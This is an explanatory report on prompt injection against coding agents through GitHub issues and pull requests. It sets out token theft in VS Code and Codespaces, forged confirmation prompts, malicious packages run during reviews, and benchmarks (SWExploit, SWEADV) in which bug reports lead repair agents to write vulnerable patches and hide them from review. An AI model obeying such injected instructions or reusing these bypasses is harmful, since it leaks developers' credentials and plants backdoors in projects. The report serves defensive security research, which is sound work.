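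An issue doesn't have a commit hash, but GitHub could save its text when a maintainer assigns it and give Copilot that copy. If an attacker edited the issue while the maintainer had the page open, the saved text might still differ from what the maintainer read. That would be much harder to exploit, because the attacker can't see when a maintainer is reading. Saving the version displayed on the maintainer's page would prevent this mismatch.

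None of this helps if the approved version already contains a hidden payload. In the Trail of Bits attack, the text didn't change after the maintainer assigned the issue. A hash of the text would have covered both the request for translations and the instructions among the picture tags, and Copilot would have received what the maintainer had approved. Khan's payload would also have got through if he had put it in the link from the start and the maintainer hadn't checked the address.

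Filters for hidden text don't stop an attacker who can change the issue after the maintainer has checked it. The attacker can leave the payload visible because the maintainer won't see the new version in time, and a visible payload would pass the filter. A project therefore needs to make sure both that the agent gets the version the maintainer approved and that the maintainer could see all of that version.

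Proulx also recommends two measures that don't depend on what the maintainer saw. A project can allow only its administrators to change workflow files, which would have stopped Copilot from adding one. It can also keep its important secrets in a protected environment, so that a workflow needs another person's approval to use them. This would help even if a malicious workflow had already reached a trusted branch.

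## Issues that took over agents in code editors and Codespaces

Copilot in VS Code has fewer limits than the cloud agent and can access credentials. The published attacks on editor agents mostly tried to steal those credentials or run the attacker's code, rather than asking for a malicious change to the project.

### How an issue becomes a prompt

An editor agent usually reads an issue because the developer asks about it, but some agents also look for issues themselves. According to NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, Cursor's standing instructions to its model in 2025 described issues and pull requests as useful sources and directed it to fetch the full text whenever a title or summary looked relevant.

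In Codespaces, an issue can reach the agent in fewer steps. GitHub's *VSCode Copilot agent mode in Codespaces* (2025) announced a button on the issue's page that creates a Codespace, opens it in a new browser tab and starts Copilot on the issue. GitHub described the issue's text as context for the agent, but Orca Security found that Copilot receives the text as a prompt as soon as the Codespace opens.

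This makes the attacker's job easier, because the stranger's text apparently is the user's request, rather than something that comes with it. Orca researcher Roi Nisimi tested this with an issue that asked for a dark mode and also told Copilot to talk like a pirate, which it did.

### GitHub's own tests of Copilot in VS Code

In August 2025, GitHub published a security assessment of Copilot's agent mode in VS Code by its researcher Michael Stepankin, whose findings The Stack summarised. VS Code let the agent use some tools automatically, such as the file reader, because confirming every call would be tedious. It asked the user before riskier actions, such as installing an extension. Stepankin tested whether an issue could make the agent do something harmful without confirmation, and GitHub described three ways that worked.

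| Tool | Why the user wasn't asked first | Result | What VS Code changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page fetcher | A faulty check mistook the attacker's site for a trusted one | A GitHub token reached an outside site | It asks before fetching a new address |
| Built-in browser | It was meant for testing local websites but also opened outside ones | A GitHub token reached an outside site | It asks before opening a new address |
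| File editor | It saved changes before the user chose to keep or undo them | A program started on the user's computer | The agent can't edit files outside the open project |

In each test, Stepankin asked Copilot about an issue he had written. In the first attack, Copilot, using GPT-4o, read a token from a file on his computer and put it in the address of a page on his website. The issue also contained an instruction to finish with a reassuring sentence, so a user who had asked for a summary might not have noticed the attack.

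In the third attack, Copilot edited the setting that controls how VS Code starts the GitHub MCP server. VS Code reloaded the setting and ran the program Stepankin had put there, the computer's calculator. Security researchers often use the calculator as a harmless stand-in for malicious software. This attack was easier to notice because VS Code displayed the edit, but the calculator opened before Stepankin could undo the edit.

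Johann Rehberger and Markus Vervier independently found similar problems with immediate edits. In Rehberger's version, Copilot turned off VS Code's confirmations by editing a settings file inside the project, so a ban on edits outside the project wouldn't have helped. Rehberger reported that Microsoft fixed this in August. In September, GitHub (2025) announced that VS Code would ask before the agent edited certain sensitive files, including some inside the project.

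Even Claude Sonnet 4, the most resistant model in these tests, could be misled. Stepankin found that a payload worked better if it imitated parts of Copilot's own prompt. VS Code also set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. This is useful for coding, but it means a payload that works once will probably work again on the same prompt. GitHub published no success rates.

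Stepankin's attacks went no further than stealing a token and opening the calculator. He didn't use the token to change a repository, and GitHub doesn't explain in its account what the token would have allowed him to do.

### RoguePilot and the token inside a Codespace

GitHub recommended running the agent in a container or a Codespace. But a Codespace contains a credential of its own. GitHub automatically gives it a token, which according to Orca usually has read and write access to the repository. In February 2026, Orca described an attack called RoguePilot that stole this token:

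1. The attacker opens a pull request that contains a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file. This link points to the place where the Codespace stores its token.
2. The attacker opens an issue with instructions for Copilot, which an HTML comment can hide from people.
3. A developer opens a Codespace from the issue, and Copilot receives the issue's text.
4. Copilot loads the files from the attacker's pull request, which puts the link in the project's folder.
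5. Copilot reads the link and gets the token.
6. Copilot creates a data file containing a web address with the token at the end. VS Code automatically requests the address, which sends the token to the attacker's server.

Copilot's file tools were supposed to stay inside the project's folder, but they didn't check where the link in that folder led.

The last step resembles the image leaks from Duo and Copilot Chat, but it uses a feature of the editor. A JSON file can give the address of a schema, which describes what the file should contain. VS Code downloads the schema to check the file and suggest corrections. Nisimi already knew from earlier research on Cursor with Ari Marzouk that this download could leak data. Cursor had responded by turning off automatic schema downloads by default, but they were still on in Codespaces.

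Orca wrote that GitHub responded promptly and worked with it on a fix. The Hacker News reported that Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had patched the flaw. Neither explained what the patch changed. Orca recommended several measures, any of which could have stopped this attack: not prompting the agent automatically, limiting schema downloads, and refusing to follow links that lead out of the project. According to a May 2026 description of the button, Copilot still acts on the issue's text automatically, so GitHub probably chose one of the other measures.

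Orca's published steps end when the token reaches the attacker's server and don't include a commit made with the token, although Orca called the result a full takeover of the repository.

### A confirmation that checked the wrong location

The May 2026 description comes from *RCE in VS Code Copilot Chat*, a post by ahacker1 on the website of the security company Hacktron. ahacker1 had previously found a way to run code through the same button. After VS Code added confirmations for sensitive files, he asked Hacktron to look for a way around them.

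Hacktron found a flaw in a tool that edits files by applying a patch, a list of changes to one or more files. A patch can also move a file. VS Code checked the file's original location, but not its destination, to decide whether to ask the user for approval. An attacker could therefore make Copilot create a harmless file and then move it over a protected one.

In the demonstration, the payload described the changes as audit logging that a company's legal department required. Copilot replaced the project's Git settings with a version that would run the attacker's command the next time Git contacted GitHub. It also changed the editor's settings so that this would happen automatically. The command then sent the Codespace's token to an outside server.

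The post isn't quite consistent about what the developer has to do. It says the attack needs no further interaction after the developer clicks the button, but also that they are likely to approve the change to the editor's settings. So the developer may have had to approve one harmless-looking edit.

ahacker1 calls this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, the same category as Khan's attack on the cloud agent. But Khan had to change an issue within a few seconds, whereas here the attacker didn't need to change anything after the check. The whole patch was available from the start, and VS Code overlooked part of it.

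The attack worked best with GPT-4.1 and more slowly with the smaller GPT-5 mini and Raptor mini. It failed with Claude models because they didn't have access to the vulnerable tool, so the failure doesn't show whether they would have obeyed the issue. Copilot chose the model automatically when someone used the button, and it might choose Claude for paying customers. The issue version therefore worked only on people who had no Copilot licence and had the Claude models turned off.

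ahacker1 doesn't mention a fix, but Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) very probably describes the same flaw. The advisory, from 10 February, covers a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw that let prompt injection lead to running code. It credits Alexander Tan and an anonymous researcher, and GitLab's *Ask a hacker* (2024) identifies ahacker1 as Alexander Siyou Tan. If this is the same flaw, Microsoft fixed it in VS Code 1.109.2, three months before the post appeared.

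Microsoft had already listed another way around the protection for sensitive files in November 2025, about two months after the confirmation was introduced. The attacker placed a malicious file in a repository and waited for a user to ask Copilot to review it.

### From a stolen token to a malicious commit

ahacker1's demonstration also stopped at the token, so none of these three reports shows a malicious commit. In the two Codespace attacks, the remaining step would be short if the token had write access, although a required review could still keep the change out of the default branch. The token might also expire first. Orca recommended shorter lifetimes but didn't say how long the stolen token lasted.

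None of the three researchers tried the more direct attack of having the editor agent add a backdoor to the project's code. This may be because VS Code displays the agent's edits to the developer, who can undo them. Stealing a token avoids that review, and the attacker can use the token later.

### Misleading the person who approves

The attacks on VS Code avoided confirmations or made them check the wrong thing. In September 2025, the security company Checkmarx demonstrated an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent for the terminal, in which the agent did ask for permission. Checkmarx's *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes how an issue let the attacker control much of what the developer saw.

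The researchers used a shortcut, recommended in Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, that makes the agent read an issue and work on a fix. Their issue contained instructions to run a command and attach a very long passage of harmless text to it. Claude Code asked the developer for permission, but the request was so long that the command had scrolled off the top of the terminal. In the most convincing version, the visible part looked like a security report that recommended fixing a serious flaw. If the developer pressed Enter, the attacker's command ran and opened the calculator.

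Checkmarx wrote that this fooled every developer it tested, but it didn't say how many it tested. The developers had all agreed to take part, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own work, or more careful because they probably knew that a security company was testing them. Checkmarx also acknowledged that the attack doesn't work on every run.

In another test, the command installed a package that tried to give the attacker remote control of the computer. The package's code ran, but the connection failed because the computer lacked a required program. As in the attacks on Copilot, the researchers didn't go on to commit anything.

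Anthropic didn't consider this a vulnerability and expects users to scroll up and read the entire request. Doing so would have revealed the command in these tests, although Checkmarx found it hard to spot even when looking for it. Checkmarx's later post, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, explained that an attacker can put harmless text before the command as well, so a user who scrolls to the top sees nothing suspicious there either. The attacker can also influence the one-line description Claude Code displays with the request.

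Checkmarx suggested limiting the length of these requests and writing the description only after the command is final. Both seem worthwhile, since developers rarely need to approve a command that fills several screens. The company also considered having a program check each request before the user sees it, but warned that prompt injection could fool the program too if it used a language model.

Users can read the whole request and still miss an attack. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described attacks on six coding agents. The attacks used the same kind of symbolic link as RoguePilot, but began with a malicious repository instead of an issue. In Claude Code, the model's reasoning identified a supposed project settings file as a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer, but the confirmation showed only the harmless name. Windsurf, another code editor, changed the file before the user could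 accept or reject the edit. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, and current versions of Claude Code warn users about such links.

### An ordinary command with a harmful result

A confirmation can also be accurate but unhelpful, as NVIDIA's researchers showed in an attack on Cursor presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. They created a fake Python library and opened an issue claiming that its Windows version was broken. The issue included a command that supposedly reproduced the error but actually downloaded and ran their program.

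Anthropic's demonstration agent for computer use, which works from screenshots, ran the command when the user asked for help with open issues. This gave the researchers remote control of the computer. Cursor read the same issue, warned the user about the risk and refused.

The researchers then moved the suspicious command from the text to the installation script of a Python package and opened a pull request that added this package to the library's requirements. When the user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it loaded the proposed changes and installed the required packages to test them. This ran the malicious code and again gave the researchers control of the computer.

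Cursor's auto-run feature was on, so it didn't ask before installing anything. NVIDIA recommended requiring a person's approval for sensitive commands, but here the person would presumably have seen the standard command for installing a Python project's requirements, which developers run all the time. To catch the attack, they would have had to look at the pull request first and question the new package.

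This attack barely depends on prompt injection. A developer who tested the pull request by hand would have run the same malicious code. The agent makes running it more likely, because a person who asks for a review may not expect the agent to install and run a stranger's code. NVIDIA's demonstration ended with the attacker in control of the machine. An attacker could then use the developer's credentials to commit code, but the demonstration didn't show this.

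### How much protection a confirmation gives

Confirmation prompts are most useful when the harmful action looks out of place. If a developer asks for a summary of an issue and VS Code shows a prompt to open an unfamiliar website, the developer has good reason to refuse. Prompts are less useful when the action fits the task, such as installing packages during a review, or when they leave out information the developer needs to make the decision.

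Microsoft's current documentation for VS Code recognises these limits. *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises users to check the actual commands, file paths and addresses instead of relying on the agent's explanation. Following this advice would help against Checkmarx's attack, but it wouldn't have revealed the destination that VS Code failed to check in ahacker1's attack, or the contents of NVIDIA's package. *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns of the approval fatigue that DevClass described after the Pac-Man attack.

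One response is to ask users for approval less often. By default, VS Code runs common read-only commands automatically. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* calls the editor's automatic approval of terminal commands "not a security boundary", partly because disguised commands can get past the rules. Users can also have a language model judge each action, so that the editor asks only about those the model doesn't approve. People may then read the remaining requests more carefully, but Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes.

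A sandbox limits what a command can reach, whether or not anyone notices the attack. In 2025, Checkmarx doubted that a coding agent could be useful in a proper sandbox. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now has an optional sandbox that restricts its commands' access to files and the network. VS Code's sandbox is still in preview, or experimental on Windows, and allows outgoing network connections unless the user restricts them.

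VS Code's sandbox covers terminal commands but not the built-in file tools, so it probably wouldn't have stopped ahacker1's attack, which used one of those tools to change the settings. It probably also wouldn't have stopped the last step of RoguePilot, in which the editor itself contacted the attacker's server. It would have been more useful against a malicious package like NVIDIA's, particularly with network access restricted.

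NVIDIA recommended running unsupervised agents in a separate virtual machine with limited network access and little access to sensitive data. A Codespace is a separate virtual machine, but RoguePilot worked because the Codespace contained a token that could write to the repository.

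## Bug reports that lead repair agents to write vulnerable patches

Academic researchers have studied bug reports that lead an agent to write vulnerable code, which is a more direct threat to a project than stolen credentials. They tested repair agents, which are coding agents that turn bug reports into patches. None of the attacks needed hidden text.

### A real bug with false evidence

Suppose a program crashes when someone opens an empty file. A stranger reports the crash accurately, but adds an error message about a missing helper function and says the helper should run whatever clean-up command the file names. The repair agent fixes the crash and also writes the helper, because the report makes it look like part of the same bug. Anyone who gets a user to open a file can now run commands on that user's computer.

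Here the malicious request looks like part of the bug report, whereas the attacker who put a backdoor in a lock file had to hide the malicious request because it had nothing to do with the visible one. The difference isn't perfectly sharp, since the bug report still tells the agent what to do, as any useful bug report does.

### How SWExploit builds a report

Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, presented SWExploit, a program that rewrites genuine bug reports in this way. It works in three steps:

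1. **Find a place in the program.** SWExploit starts from the functions in the report's traceback, the list of function calls that Python prints when a program crashes. It runs the program again to see what data each function receives and keeps those that take text. A language model then picks the most suitable one.
2. **Invent supporting evidence.** A model writes a false traceback, false code for reproducing the error, and a requirement that describes the supposedly missing function. It blends these into the original report, most of which stays the same.
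3. **Refine the report.** SWExploit gives the report to a repair agent and checks whether the patch contains the vulnerable function and calls it. If not, a model rewrites the report and tries again, up to ten times.

The vulnerable code runs only when the function receives text that starts with a phrase the attacker chose. The project's tests don't use that phrase, so they never run the vulnerable code and still pass.

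In one set-up, the share of patches with an exploitable vulnerability fell from 77% to 1% when the researchers skipped the first step, choosing the right place. This was presumably because the agent wrote a vulnerable function that no other code called.

### Three ways to count a success

A vulnerable patch that breaks the program will probably be rejected, so the studies have to measure both whether a patch works and whether it is vulnerable. *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines three rates over N attempts, based on the number of patches that pass the functional tests (F), contain the intended weakness (I), and do both (S).

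- **F/N** is the fix rate.
- **I/N** is the injection success rate.
- **S/N** is the attack success rate.

In this invented example, an attacker sends 100 misleading reports to each of two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that pass the tests (F) | 10 | 60 |
| Patches with the weakness (I) | 80 | 50 |
| Patches with both (S) | 9 | 36 |
| F/N | 10% | 60% |
| I/N | 80% | 50% |
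| S/N | 9% | 36% |

A project that merges whatever passes its tests would merge 9 of agent A's 80 vulnerable patches and 36 of agent B's. S/N is therefore the rate that matters for this project. Agent B, the better programmer, is more dangerous to it, although agent A looks worse if we count only weaknesses.

S/N has to be measured directly because Agent B's other two totals are consistent with any value of S from 10 to 50, depending on how many passing patches are also vulnerable.

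Some studies also report S/F, the share of passing patches that are vulnerable. This share is 90% for agent A and 60% for agent B. A maintainer can use it to judge how far to trust a passing patch that came from a malicious report, but it doesn't measure how often the agent produces one.

### What SWExploit achieved

Chen and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that check whether a patch works. They attacked three repair agents: SWE-agent, its simpler relative mini-SWE-agent, and ExpeRepair. They tried twelve combinations of these agents with five models that are now old (Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash).

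The study's headline success rate of 91% is the S/F for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. That combination fixed only 11% of the bugs, so its S/N was about 10%. Measured by S/N, the most dangerous combination was SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. It fixed 45% of the bugs, and 87% of those patches were vulnerable, so its S/N was about 39%. Across all twelve combinations, I/N ranged from 69% to 83% and S/N from about 8% to 39%.

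The researchers also tried to exploit the weaknesses with inputs they wrote by hand. These worked on 10% to 73% of the passing patches, depending on the combination. They call these figures a lower bound because other inputs might have worked on more patches.

However, some of the successful attacks might do a project little harm. In one patch that the researchers published as an example, the agent correctly fixed a misleading hint in Django, a popular tool for building websites. The vulnerable function appears only in two new test scripts that the agent left behind. The patch counts as a success because the scripts call the function, even though Django never does. The success rates don't show how many other patches were like this.

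### Two other studies from 2025

In *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025) had Devstral, a small open model, write 51 bug reports for copies of five Python projects, then gave the reports to SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. The reports usually described invented problems and supported them with invented evidence. One described a recent Django security fix as breaking legitimate web pages and listed the lines to remove. The agent removed them, which restored the old vulnerability.

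In 46 of the 51 cases, or 90%, the patch did what the attacker wanted. But 13 of the reports were only meant to waste the project's time. Of the other 38, 33 produced the intended harm and 24 produced patches that caused no new test failures. Przymus and colleagues don't say how many did both, but the number must be between 19 and 24, or 50% to 63% of the 38. This isn't quite the same as S/N, because most of these reports had no real bug to fix.

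In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method. They added a few lines of programming advice to a genuine bug report and gave it to the agent once, without refining it. For example, to make the agent expose private information, they recommended logging more data for debugging. With GPT-5 mini and the OpenHands agent, this attack succeeded 40.7% of the time.

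Getting agents to write other kinds of weakness was harder. Peng and colleagues suggest that agents treat extra logging as helpful but have learned to avoid more obviously unsafe code. They also found weaknesses in 4.3% to 6.0% of the correct patches that mini-SWE-agent wrote with no attacker involved, so a vulnerable patch doesn't prove that somebody tampered with the report.

| | Chen and colleagues | Peng and colleagues | Przymus and colleagues |
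|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Real bug | Real bug | Mostly invented complaints |
| What the attacker adds | False error, code and requirement | General programming advice | A false reason for a harmful change |
| Refined against the agent | Up to ten times | No | Not for each report, though the researchers developed the method on one project |
| Agents and models | 12 combinations | 12 combinations | 1 combination |
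| Does a success have to pass the tests? | Reported both ways | Yes | No, reported separately |

Chen and colleagues adapted the other two methods and ran them on their own 300 bugs. Neither made more than 20% of the passing patches vulnerable. But they counted a weakness only if other code calls it, and only SWExploit was designed to meet this condition, so the comparison favours SWExploit.

### SWEADV's 750 reports

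SWExploit tailors each report to a particular agent, which makes it hard to compare agents fairly. In 2026, Trad and colleagues published SWEADV, a fixed set of reports that anyone can give to any repair agent. Simin Chen and Baishakhi Ray worked on both SWExploit and SWEADV.

SWEADV starts from 150 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a version of the benchmark whose tasks people have checked. Each bug has five misleading reports, one for each type of weakness:

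- **Command execution** runs a command that the attacker supplies.
- **Unsafe deserialisation** rebuilds a stored object from the attacker's data, which can run code.
- **Path traversal** writes a file to a place the attacker chooses.
- **Denial of service** makes the program do a huge amount of work on a particular input.
- **Weak hashing** protects sensitive values with an outdated method that attackers can break.

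The researchers first used the bug's known fix to find the function that needed changing. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a report that described the original bug and presented the vulnerable code as ordinary maintenance. The researchers tested the report on mini-SWE-agent, also running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept it only if the agent's patch contained the vulnerable code and called it. Otherwise, Gemini tried again with feedback.

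The researchers then tested mini-SWE-agent with three other models. A separate program checked each patch for the weakness, and the researchers ran the patches to confirm they could trigger it.

| Model | Fix rate on the original reports | F/N | I/N | S/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% |

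On average, 51.7% of the reports led to a patch that passed the tests and contained the weakness. The agents fixed about as many bugs as before, so a project wouldn't notice a drop in quality. GPT-5 Mini fixed more, perhaps because the misleading reports gave more detailed instructions.

The attack's success rate varied somewhat with the type of weakness. It was highest for weak hashing, at 64.0% with MiniMax-M2.5, and lowest for path traversal, at 40.0% with DeepSeek-R. The researchers suggest that a weak hash fits easily into a small helper function, while code that writes files is more likely to disrupt the program or its tests.

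They also ran SWExploit's reports on the same three models and got an S/N of only 18.8% to 26.4%. This is weak evidence about which method is better, because they had to reconstruct the reports for four of the five weaknesses, and nobody had refined them against these models.

A stronger model didn't help on the hardest cases. Trad and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the 206 reports that had worked on all three other models, and S/N was 85.4%. They suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions more closely. That may be true, but this test can't show it, because it used only reports that had already worked on the other three. Opus 4.5 might have done much better on the remaining 544.

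SWEADV's vulnerable code takes the attacker's input from an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on. A stranger who can post an issue usually can't change those settings on somebody else's server, so the attacker would need another way to access the server, or a report that connects the weakness to something outsiders can reach.

### Can another model catch the report or the patch?

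Trad and colleagues asked four models to judge the reports before any agent saw them. The judges were right 44.5% of the time on average with a simple prompt, and 62.3% with a list of warning signs, such as invented functions and unsafe handling of input. The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached 66.0%.

Those figures depend on how many of the reports were malicious. The published scores are consistent with a test on all 750 misleading reports and the 150 originals in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about 59% of the misleading reports and rarely flagged an original. A project could use such a judge to stop some attacks, but not as its only protection.

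Checking the finished patches was no easier. Semgrep and Bandit are programs that search code for known dangerous patterns. Semgrep flagged at most 39.6% of the successful attacks, and Bandit at most 13.2%. Models that saw the patch and these warnings were right 55.4% of the time on average. Also giving them the bug report raised the average to 65.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 75.8%.

The researchers sampled 600 attacks that the combined check had missed. In 359 of them, the judge had misclassified the dangerous code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In one case, the attacker used the report to request an option to skip some checks. The patch also searched the computer's settings for secrets and saved weakly hashed copies of them to disk, and the judge accepted this as part of the feature. In another 161, the judge required the report to state malicious intent openly, which a competent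 attacker would never do.

Przymus and colleagues had similar trouble with older tools. Their best filter, a prompt for OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged 24 of the 51 reports and raised 3 false alarms on 100 real issues. GitHub's code scanner, CodeQL, flagged none of the patches. Copilot's code review made security comments on 30 of them, but it put only one comment in its most prominent category and many of the others in a separate section that a reviewer had to open.

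Watching the agent work may not help much either. Peng and colleagues replaced an agent's intermediate steps with a recording from a clean run, so that nothing looked wrong until the final patch. Kimi K2 still produced the information leak in 47.5% of cases, compared with 54.2% without the replacement.

### How far the results apply to real projects

The benchmarks make the attack easier in some ways. They supply real bugs with known fixes and tests. Outside a benchmark, an attacker has to find or invent a suitable bug, and a maintainer has to give the report to an agent. SWEADV also used the known fix to choose where to put the weakness, which an attacker couldn't do with an unfixed bug. It kept only reports that had already worked on one model, so its success rates don't apply to misleading reports in general.

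SWExploit's attacker can test and refine each report on the target agent up to ten times. This is realistic if the attacker can test on a copy of the project and knows which agent the project uses. Without refinement, S/N for mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 fell only from about 34% to 25%. Chen and colleagues found that reports refined against one model often worked on others.

The biggest gap in these studies is that none tested whether an unsuspecting maintainer would accept the patches. Chen and colleagues assume that the project merges passing patches automatically or has a careless reviewer. Przymus and colleagues had a software developer and a security specialist read their reports. Both found the reports plausible at first glance, but after a closer look they thought people could stop most of them. A report asking for all of a computer's settings to be sent to an outside server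 was an obvious problem, but requests to undo a security fix were harder to recognise.

Many agents' patches may not get that closer look. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had opened on GitHub. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and most of the rest had reviews only from AI tools. But a maintainer can read a change and merge it without leaving a review. In projects where the researchers could compare agents with people, 35% of people's pull requests lacked a review, against 29% of agents'. The figures show that a project can't count on somebody having checked a patch, but not that maintainers are especially careless with agents.

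### Why removing hidden text doesn't help

A filter for hidden text compares what the agent receives with what a person can see, so it misses these attacks, in which the two are the same. The false traceback and the false requirement are ordinary text, placed where maintainers expect tracebacks and requirements. Filtering out every traceback and requirement would make honest bug reports useless too.

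Rewording the report doesn't help much either. Chen and colleagues had a model rephrase each report before the agent read it. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the share of passing patches that were vulnerable fell only from 80% to 76%. This isn't surprising, because a faithful rewording keeps the false requirement.

An attacker may not need a suspicious requirement. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) split each vulnerability across three harmless-looking tasks, and nine newer coding agents wrote exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases. This attack requires access to the project's internal task list.

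Filtering by author, as Lockdown mode does, would block these reports along with strangers' honest ones. A project that wants to use strangers' reports has to check what they claim. An agent could run the unpatched program to see whether the reported error occurs, which should expose an invented traceback. It can't check a requirement this way, because a requirement describes what somebody wants the program to do, and only the maintainers can say whether they want it too.

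## Attempts found on GitHub and how current models respond

Researchers ran nearly all the published demonstrations on their own projects. In November 2026, Nakibly and Babo reported how often people try such attacks on real projects. They searched about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found 43 hidden attacks on other people's agents, or about one in 3.3 million items. When they replayed the 43 attacks on five recent models, only the smallest model followed the instructions in any of them.

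### How the search worked

The search covered every public issue and pull request that people created on GitHub from June to September 2026, which made up two thirds of the material. The rest came from GH Archive, a partial public record of GitHub activity. It extended the search back to August 2025 and added comments, which the main collection left out.

The researchers first tried searching for typical attack phrases. In one month of GitHub text this gave them 123 candidates, but 116 were false alarms, mostly ordinary English that happened to match or people discussing prompt injection. So they looked for hidden text instead and narrowed it down in stages:

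| Stage | Items left |
|---|---|
| Everything collected | 142,716,078 |
| Items with hidden text, apart from routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by GPT-5.6 Terra, a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Not copied entirely from a project's template | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand as text meant for an AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

Relying on the models alone would have made the count of attacks more than twenty times too high. Terra labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 candidates as attacks, but the manual reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that Terra had put in a milder category.

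Nakibly and Babo counted a text as an attack if it was meant to turn an agent against somebody else's interests. They excluded people's tests of their own agents and 11 harmless probes openly labeled as security tests. Some of the 43 attacks they counted may still be research. Six of them sent data to services that researchers often use to confirm that an attack worked, though criminals can use them too.

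### What the attackers wanted

This table groups the study's list of attacks by goal and by the kind of agent each one targeted. A triage agent labels and sorts new issues.

| Goal | Triage agent | Build pipeline agent | Review agent | Any agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 19 |
| Misuse the agent for a side job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
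| Total | 17 | 5 | 2 | 19 | 43 |

The first three columns mostly describe agents that start automatically. Attackers can reach these agents more easily because no maintainer has to choose the issue first. Nine of the 43 payloads named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them must have read the project's workflow files beforehand. Nineteen of the 43 were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

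Of the 19 attacks on any agent that read the item, 11 were copies of one issue, which a single account posted in 11 of its own repositories on 9 June. The issue required any agent that took on the work to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project. This is a nuisance, but it doesn't endanger anybody's code. Without these copies, the total falls to 32, or about one in 4.5 million items.

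That leaves eight attacks that a person might plausibly have passed to a coding agent. One looks a lot like GitHub's tests of Copilot in VS Code. Its hidden text was disguised as an internal task for Claude Code, with instructions to read the project's secrets file and then contact an outside server, supposedly to check one of the secrets. The user wasn't supposed to find out. The target was a personal project with no stars.

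On 10 November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Only one of the attacked projects, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed the attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but a closed issue keeps its text, so an editor agent that searches old bug reports can still read it.

### One request for dishonest code

Only one of the attacks the paper describes asked an agent to put something harmful in a project's code. The project was Kings_Herald, a small game bot for the chat service Discord. The bot files users' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner has a coding agent implement them.

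One of these issues, from September 2026, requested a new command. It also contained hidden instructions for the agent to make the command give the requester a million points every time somebody used it. The agent was supposed to keep this secret during review and was allowed to disguise the requester's name in the code.

Like the Trail of Bits attack on Copilot, the plan combined a reasonable feature with a hidden addition and a request for secrecy. But only a game score was at stake, and this agent would have had to write the dishonest code itself. Nakibly and Babo don't report whether it did.

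Their advice is to remove hidden text from outsiders and keep what a project's own members and bots write. In this case, the project's own bot filed the issue, so a filter that trusted the bot would have let the outsider's payload through.

The study's table lists four more attempts to misuse an agent, all in obscure repositories, but doesn't include their instructions. The researchers were looking for code insertion, since their screening model could choose "backdoor insertion" as an attempt's goal. If they sorted the goals correctly, there are at most four other cases like Kings_Herald among the 43.

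None of the attacks they describe used a lock file, like Trail of Bits' attack, or copied private repositories into a public pull request, like Invariant's. The closest published match for most of the thefts is Guan's work on stealing credentials from agents in GitHub Actions.

### Five models and 43 real payloads

The census doesn't show whether any agent obeyed the posted attacks. To estimate this, Nakibly and Babo gave each attack to five models offline. Each model received the item's title and raw text, short instructions for the kind of agent the attacker had targeted, and simulated tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The researchers recorded which tools the model called in a single response, but didn't run any of them.

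Each model also received the same item with the hidden HTML comments removed. An action counted as obeying the attacker only if the model took it with the comments present and not with them removed.

| Model | Obeyed, fully or partly | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
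| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna followed the instructions in 8 of the 43 attacks, or 19%. In four of these, it tried to leak or print information about the machine it was supposedly running on, and in the other four it applied labels the attacker wanted. With the comments removed, no model did anything the attackers had asked for.

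Luna's failure rate is higher if the eleven copied issues count as one. It followed none of the 16 attempts to misuse an agent, so all its failures came from the other 27. Seven of the eight failures involved triage agents, which run on every new issue, so using a small model for them is a natural way to save money. A maintainer who assigns a bug to a coding agent will presumably use a stronger model.

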